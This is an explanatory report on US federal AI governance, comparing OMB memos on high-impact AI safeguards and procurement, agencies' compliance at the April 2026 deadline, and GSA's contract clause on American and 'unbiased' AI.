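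M-24-10 also required agencies to let people choose a human alternative to rights-impacting AI, where practicable. That requirement would not have helped the claimants in the example, because OMB exempted AI used solely to prevent, detect or investigate fraud. Its loss matters more to someone who wants a person, rather than a face-matching system, to check their identity.

Before M-25-21, agencies using rights-impacting AI had to check whether its performance differed significantly between demographic groups and whether other data could act as a proxy for a protected characteristic such as race. They had to reduce disparities that led to unlawful discrimination or "harmful bias", or that decreased equity, and to consult affected communities, including underserved ones. M-25-21 keeps the monitoring for possible violations of civil rights law and mentions unlawful discrimination as a harm to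 plan for, but drops the broader duties.

OMB also loosened the timetable for checking systems in use. M-24-10 required a human review at least once a year by an authority not directly involved in developing or operating the system, and the review had to include new real-world testing. M-25-21 requires periodic review but sets no minimum frequency.

### Tidying or weakening?

M-24-10 had 34 pages and about 14,700 words, while M-25-21 has 25 pages and about 9,700 words. Friedler and Selbst acknowledge that some of the cuts may have been only editing. M-24-10 set separate monitoring duties for AI in general and for discrimination by rights-impacting AI, so merging the two categories removed the need for some repetition. M-24-10 was also the first memo of its kind and had to explain to agencies how to assess AI, which M-25-21 had less need to do.

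The passage on expected benefits can be read as keeping the earlier standard or loosening it. M-24-10 said agencies should show that AI was better suited to the task than the alternatives. M-25-21 asks them to assess its effects "as compared to existing agency processes". An agency could do the same analysis under either memo, but under M-25-21 it could also report that the AI was no better and go ahead.

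Friedler and Selbst conclude that OMB probably meant to weaken the rules on discrimination. The words "equity" and "bias" are gone, and the duty to reduce disparities has become a duty to "implement appropriate mitigations". They see the loss of notice and opt-out as a shift from individual rights towards managing risk in general. For notice and opt-out, this reading is more convincing than the view that the changes were only editorial, because nothing left in M-25-21 serves the same purpose.

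Because the duty covers only unlawful discrimination, its scope also depends on what the administration considers unlawful. In Executive Order 14281, signed later in April 2025, Trump rejected disparate-impact liability, declaring that it "violates our Constitution". Under that doctrine, a policy can be discriminatory because it harms one group more than others without adequate justification, even if nobody intended the harm. Friedler and Selbst respond that the order misstates current law and that disparate impact matters much more for algorithms than intentional discrimination does.

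To see why, suppose that in the fraud example 10 percent of honest claimants belong to an ethnic minority, and the model wrongly flags 14 percent of them but only 4 percent of everyone else. The overall rate is still 5 percent, so nobody would notice the difference without comparing groups. Under M-24-10, the agency had to make that comparison and reduce any disparity that was harmful or inequitable. Under M-25-21, an official who followed the order's view of the law could conclude that an unintended disparity requires no action, although the memo does not forbid the agency to fix it.

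### What agencies had done by the April 2026 deadline

Results were mixed when the deadline passed on April 3, 2026, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The article drew on inquiries to 28 agencies and on their published inventories.

The VA had the largest task, filling in nine fields about safeguards for each of its 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. It retired four other uses or moved them back to pre-deployment. The Labor Department reported that it had applied every safeguard to its one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information, and had paused or discontinued any use that did not meet the requirements.

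Other agencies' inventories showed gaps. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory listed the independent review as incomplete and monitoring as in development. The State Department's two remaining high-impact uses had no information about appeals. The EPA's one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet all the requirements. The Justice, Commerce, Transportation, Health and Human Services and Homeland Security departments had not posted updates.

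Agencies write these inventories themselves, and a completed field does not prove that the safeguard works. Friedler told FedScoop that the VA's 2025 disclosures described its risk management in less detail than its 2024 disclosures. She acknowledged that the VA might still be taking the same care but publishing less about it.

FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (January 2026) reported that ICE had been using Mobile Fortify since May 2025 without a finished impact assessment. The app, which checks people's faces and fingerprints against government records, also had no completed monitoring protocols, fail-safe or appeal process. ICE had started using its résumé-screening tool while "pre-deployment" testing was still under way.

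DHS published its revised inventory in July, more than three months late. It filled in most of the safeguard information, but FedScoop found exceptions. ICE had moved a license plate reader, in operation since September 2025, back to pilot status and deleted all of the tool's safeguard entries, which had read "in-progress". The tool was exempt from the full requirements if it met the conditions for a pilot, but ICE did not explain the change. The Transportation Security Administration listed an appeal process as "not applicable" to its Answer Engine screening tool. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that the tool could lead to people being detained or kept from traveling.

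Bowman also gave DHS credit for revising the inventory and for a detailed entry on a translation tool used in immigration interviews. However, that entry showed that the tool had been in use for a year before the public inventory listed it as deployed. In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argued in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the administration's minimal transparency standards.

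**Waivers and extensions.** FedScoop identified one waiver in use in April, for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The Energy Department had waived the tool's independent review, although it didn't need to because it had classified the tool as not high-impact. Waivers could be scarce because agencies were complying, but agencies could also avoid the safeguards without a waiver by removing the high-impact label or calling a use a pilot.

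M-25-21 has no procedure for extending the deadline. M-24-10 allowed extensions of up to a year, and OMB granted them for 206 uses, according to BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024*. Agencies had cited difficulty with independent evaluations, impact assessments and emerging risks. M-25-21 gave every agency another year from April 2025. Agencies had been working on largely the same safeguards since March 2024, Bowman's colleague Quinn Anex-Ries told FedScoop.

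Agencies ended some high-impact uses, but the reasons are often unclear. By July, ICE had retired its résumé-screening tool and "Hurricane Score", which it had used since 2019 to rate how likely people were to abscond during their immigration cases. The Coast Guard had retired a tool for spotting people in distress in the water. FedScoop reported no reason for the VA's four changes. The Labor Department's statement is better evidence that the deadline had an effect, because the department tied its pauses and discontinuations to federal standards.

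### Human oversight after staff cuts

Several of the safeguards depend on having enough people to carry them out. On October 21, 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, told a conference that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because the government no longer had the resources. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rojas wanted AI agents to do the work and then report back to staff. He would let them run without a person only with minimal privileges, a strong risk management framework and continuous monitoring of the networks and tools.

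Rojas was speaking as one official about IT work, and his remarks do not show that the department had dropped oversight of any high-impact use. M-25-21 also does not require a person to approve every output. OMB accepts that waiting for human approval is not feasible for some automatic safety systems, though the agency using them must still decide what oversight is appropriate. At the same conference, Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at Customs and Border Protection, took the opposite view from Rojas and favored keeping humans in the loop.

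The fraud detector would need human reviewers as well as close monitoring of the software. Staff would have to spend nearly 3,000 hours a year checking its flags, and additional hours hearing appeals. An agency without enough staff could make the model flag fewer claims, but it would then miss more fraud. If the agency instead stopped payments without checking the flags, about 85 percent of the people it cut off would be honest claimants.

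## Buying AI: contract terms, testing and the preference for American products

If the benefits agency in the fraud example buys its model from a company, several of the safeguards depend on that company. The agency needs information and access from the vendor to judge the training data or test a new version, and the vendor has to provide them only if the contract requires it. M-25-22, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), sets out what agencies should do before, during and after such a purchase.

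### Which purchases the memo covers

M-25-22 applies to contracts that result from solicitations (requests for offers) issued on or after September 30, 2025, 180 days after the memo. It also applies when an agency uses an option to renew or extend an older contract after that date. For example, if an agency signed a one-year chatbot contract in November 2024, with options for four more years, the contract came under M-25-22 if the agency renewed it in November 2025. If the agency had instead signed for five years with no options, M-25-22 would not apply until it bought a replacement.

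This leaves a gap, because the safeguards in M-25-21 cover existing high-impact uses however old the contract is. An agency with a long contract could be required to complete an impact assessment but have no contractual right to the information it needs. OMB's earlier purchasing memo, M-24-18, *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024), addressed this by requiring agencies to identify their contracts for rights- or safety-impacting AI by November 1, 2024 and bring them into compliance by December 1.

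Both memos exempt common commercial products that contain AI. To decide whether a product qualifies, an agency considers whether it is widely sold to the public and whether it has substantial uses other than AI. An ordinary word processor that corrects spelling is exempt, but one that the agency uses mainly for its AI functions probably is not.

The memo also doesn't cover AI that a contractor uses incidentally and by choice, as when a consultant drafts a report with a chatbot the agency didn't request. OMB still considers such use a risk, and agencies must decide whether any solicitations should require vendors to disclose it.

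### From planning to closeout

An agency starts a purchase by forming a team from fields such as contracting, IT, privacy, civil rights and law. The team lists the likely risks. As far as practicable, the agency also judges early whether the system will have high-impact uses. The fraud detector would have such uses, so the agency would know from the start that it needed documents for an impact assessment.

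During market research, agencies should consider new vendors as well as established ones and ask for demonstrations in realistic conditions, including on a network like their own. OMB encourages agencies to specify the results they want rather than the methods. The benefits agency could ask for a system that finds more fraud than its caseworkers do while wrongly flagging no more than 2 percent of honest claims, and let vendors propose how to build it.

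If the planned use of AI is high-impact or reasonably likely to become so, the agency must disclose this in the solicitation when practicable. Vendors can then include the cost of the extra documentation in their offers. Before choosing an offer, the agency must test the proposed systems "to the greatest extent practicable".

Once the system is running, the agency monitors it for new risks. It should also periodically weigh the system's value against its risks and running costs, and decide in advance what would lead it to stop using the system. As soon as it decides not to extend a contract, it should agree with the vendor on how and in what format it will get its data back, and when its access will end.

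### The terms that matter most

**Data.** Contracts should permanently prohibit vendors from using non-public agency data, or the system's outputs, to train publicly or commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent. The fraud vendor could still train a version for the benefits agency alone, but without that consent it could not use claimants' records to improve a product it sells to insurers.

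**Testing.** An agency that runs an independent evaluation must choose the test data itself. The data should resemble what the system will handle in use, and the vendor should not have access to it. Otherwise the vendor could adjust the model to the test data, and a high score would be weak evidence of its accuracy on new data. OMB also lets vendors do the testing if the results are detailed enough for someone else to verify or, where feasible, reproduce.

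Contracts must also allow for regular monitoring, for example every three or six months. OMB encourages agencies to require vendors to return to the previous version if an update performs badly.

**Vendor lock-in** means dependence on one supplier because switching would cost too much. Contracts must address it where applicable, and M-25-22 suggests training agency staff, keeping data and models in reusable formats, giving the agency rights to code and models produced under the contract, and making licensing and prices clear. The fraud detector's settings and past decisions would be of little use to a second vendor if only the first vendor's software could read them.

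Under M-25-22, agencies should consider requiring vendors to give notice before adding AI features to a product already under contract. Without notice, a routine update to a case-management system could start ranking claimants by risk before anyone had checked whether the ranking was high-impact. The wording "should consider" is weak, given that such a change could trigger all seven safeguards.

**Safeguards.** Contracts must ensure compliance with the minimum practices for high-impact uses, so that the vendor agrees to support the agency in meeting them.

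### What OMB dropped from the earlier purchasing memo

Much of M-25-22 comes from M-24-18, including the exemption for common commercial products and the terms on testing and portability. M-24-18 began to apply to most new contracts on March 23, 2025, after a 180-day waiting period, and OMB replaced it eleven days later. Only its rules for contracts involving rights- or safety-impacting AI had taken effect earlier.

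| Subject | M-24-18 | M-25-22 |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | Contracts must not stop agencies from disclosing them | Contracts must not stop agencies from disclosing them internally |
| Serious AI incidents in rights- or safety-impacting systems | Vendors report them within 72 hours, or in a timely manner depending on severity, as far as practicable | No specific term |
| Biometric identification | Terms on lawful data, accuracy across groups, outside testing and usage logs | A guide to follow |
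| General-purpose generative AI | Labels on realistic synthetic media, safeguards against illegal content, results of adversarial testing | A guide to follow |
| Discrimination | Vendors identify possible biases and, where appropriate, supply test results by demographic group | Agencies consider and reduce risks to civil rights "as appropriate" |
| Origin | No preference | Preference for American AI |

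Under M-24-18, a vendor could not use the contract to stop an agency from publishing a poor test result. The word "internally" in M-25-22 means a vendor can ask for such a clause, as long as officials can still share the result within the government.

The loss of incident reporting may be more serious. M-24-18's reporting provisions covered malfunctions that harmed people's rights or safety, as well as events such as damage to critical infrastructure. If the fraud vendor discovered that an error had flagged every claimant over 80, rules on cybersecurity and privacy breaches might not require it to tell the agency. An agency can still write its own reporting term, but M-25-22 contains no reminder to do so.

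The old terms on biometrics were unusually concrete. They recommended that agencies require vendors to submit facial recognition systems, where practicable, for evaluation by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's measurement laboratory. They also recommended that a system searching for one face among many return only candidates above a set similarity score. This gave contracting officers with no technical background specific terms to copy. OMB said it would write separate "playbooks" for biometrics, generative AI and computing infrastructure.

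### What counts as American AI?

M-25-22 says it is US policy to "buy American" and to maximize the use of AI products and services "developed and produced in the United States". It cites Executive Order 14179, although that order's policy statement is about American dominance in AI rather than purchasing. M-25-21 refers more loosely to an opportunity to apply "the best of American AI".

Neither phrase is easy to apply, because the parts of an AI product can come from many countries. A California company might train a model in Texas on chips made in Taiwan, pay workers in Kenya to grade its answers, and rely on software that volunteers maintain in Germany. Another company might download a Chinese model and adapt it in Virginia. M-25-22 provides no test for whether either product is American.

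The memo also gives American products no price advantage and does not require vendors to state where they built their products. Its table of required actions omits the preference. The policy applies only "consistent with applicable law", so an agency cannot use it to override statutes on competition or trade.

The Buy American Act of 1933 favors domestic goods in many federal purchases, but Congress has exempted commercial information technology from its restrictions since 2004. Most off-the-shelf AI software would probably qualify for the exemption. In practice, M-25-22 gives an agency a reason to prefer the American product when two offers are close, but no rule for excluding the foreign one.

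The General Services Administration (GSA) tried to write such a rule for its shared contracts. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft contract clause published in March, used M-25-22's phrase to define American AI and prohibited all other AI, including any component that a non-US entity had developed, manufactured or controlled. Under a literal reading, one foreign open-source component could have disqualified an otherwise American product.

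Contractors objected to the ban, and GSA dropped it in a second draft in June. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the new draft instead required contractors to maximize their use of language models from companies incorporated in the United States. An agency can easily check where a company is incorporated, but that reveals little about where the company trained its model. The final clause still has requirements on origin and foreign control.

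### Contract terms for "unbiased" AI

On December 11, 2025, OMB issued M-26-04, a memo on large language models that carries out the July 2025 executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The order set two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means it should not manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas", and developers should not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless users ask for them or can readily see them.

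M-26-04 requires every new solicitation or order for a language model to include terms on both principles, though OMB accepts that their relevance varies. If a model summarizes cybersecurity incidents, for example, truthfulness will probably matter more than neutrality.

Agencies must request at least four things from the vendor: its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way to report biased outputs. Large developers already publish most of this. An agency can also ask for more, such as the model's standing instructions or tests that compare how it answers matched political questions. It can ask whether any training was done abroad and in which country. M-25-22 does not require that information. OMB advises against demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds.

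The terms have some force because agencies should make compliance a condition of payment and can terminate the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. But M-26-04 sets no minimum score for models and requires no independent test. Hickok (2026) criticized it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The second criticism applies mainly to contracts without renewal options, because agencies should add the terms to other contracts before next renewing them.

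### How GSA turned the rules into a clause

GSA's clause matters because agencies buy so much through its contracts. GSA released the first draft on March 6, 2026, in a routine update to its Schedule contracts, which agencies use to order common commercial products, and allowed two weeks for comments. Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) pointed out that using a routine update bypassed the normal rulemaking process. GSA then extended the deadline to April 3. It published the second draft on June 17 and received more than 75 comments on it.

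The final version took effect on October 19 as a "class deviation", a departure from GSA's usual regulations that serves as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the clause applies when the government buys a product in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. It overrides conflicting terms of service. Contractors' internal tools are generally exempt. Many potentially high-impact systems, such as conventional fraud-scoring models, are generally exempt too because they contain no language model. For those systems, agencies have only the broader terms of M-25-22.

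**Accuracy and neutrality.** The first draft required contractors to make commercial efforts to follow both of the administration's principles and named "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as an example of a dogma. The final version of the clause drops most of this. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make a model prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity when it answers factual questions. Because the clause requires only reasonable efforts, one false answer would not by itself breach the contract.

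GSA kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content", and contractors must still supply documents on the unbiased AI principles on request. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Quinn Anex-Ries thought an official could still use the wording to pressure a vendor, but he considered the shorter text much less open to political abuse. That seems right, because it no longer lists viewpoints to avoid.

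GSA's final clause gives agencies more freedom to suspend a model than the June draft did. The draft let an agency suspend a model until the vendor had dealt with performance problems, while the final clause allows suspension "at any time", with no such condition. This helps an agency that must stop a high-impact use because a safeguard is missing, even if the product works as the vendor promised.

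Contractors must also report, within seven calendar days, any material change that makes outputs materially more biased or less truthful, weakens safety limits or degrades performance. That is stronger than M-25-22's suggestion that agencies consider asking for notice of new features. But if the benefits agency used a language model to screen its 100,000 claims a year, the model would screen about 1,900 in the seven days allowed for reporting.

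**Open models.** The June draft would have extended many duties to the developers of models that contractors used. Nvidia, the chipmaker, objected that the publisher of a free model might never see any government data, and wrote that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". Palantir objected that a company offering other developers' models on its platform would be responsible for systems it did not control. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir urged GSA to withdraw the rule.

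GSA largely accepted Nvidia's argument. Contractors now need to pass the clause on only to subcontractors that handle government data. They also don't have to pass on the foreign-control requirements for "fully open" models, whose developers publish the architecture, weights, code and training data. "Open-weight" models, whose developers publish the weights but not the training code and data, are not exempt. Few developers release their training data, so most well-known downloadable models are open-weight.

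Palantir got less of what it wanted. The main contractor is still responsible for carrying out the clause and must use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors.

Under the first draft, a contractor that lost its contract for violating the unbiased AI principles would have had to pay the "reasonable" costs of removing its system, with no upper limit. The June draft introduced a cap, and the final clause sets it at 25 percent of the affected order, so a contractor would owe at most $500,000 on a $2 million order. The cap makes the risk easier to price, which matters most to small companies, but the agency would have to pay any removal costs above it.

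### Low prices and the risk of lock-in

GSA also negotiates government-wide discounts through its OneGov program. Some of its early AI deals were almost free. Anthropic offered its Claude models for $1 per user, and Google offered Gemini for $0.47 per agency until November 15, 2026. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that a 40 percent discount on usage-based prices replaced Anthropic's offer in October. OpenAI had similarly switched to usage-based pricing in September. Wilkinson reported that agencies were contending with "dependency on promotional pricing".

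The deals don't appear to violate M-25-22, which leaves agencies to choose their own protections against lock-in. In a footnote, OMB suggests favoring vendors that avoid minimum spending requirements, exclusive discounts and other incentives to buy mainly from one supplier. The program fits this advice reasonably well in two respects, since Anthropic's new agreement has no minimum purchase and agencies can choose between several companies' offers.

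But a temporary low price can create dependence even without a restrictive contract term. By the time the price expires, employees know the product and the agency may have built its procedures around it. Suppose an agency paid $1 each for 1,000 employees, or $1,000 in total, and each employee later used $50 of computing a month at list price. Even with a 40 percent discount, the agency would then pay $360,000 a year. The usage figures here are invented, and real usage is hard to forecast. The research firm Gartner warned that vendors are not transparent about how they calculate and bill usage.

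M-25-22 calls for clear prices and portable data, which would help the agency compare its options before the promotion ended. The agency would still have to pay to move its work and retrain its staff, and a competitor's introductory offer could lead to the same problem a year later.
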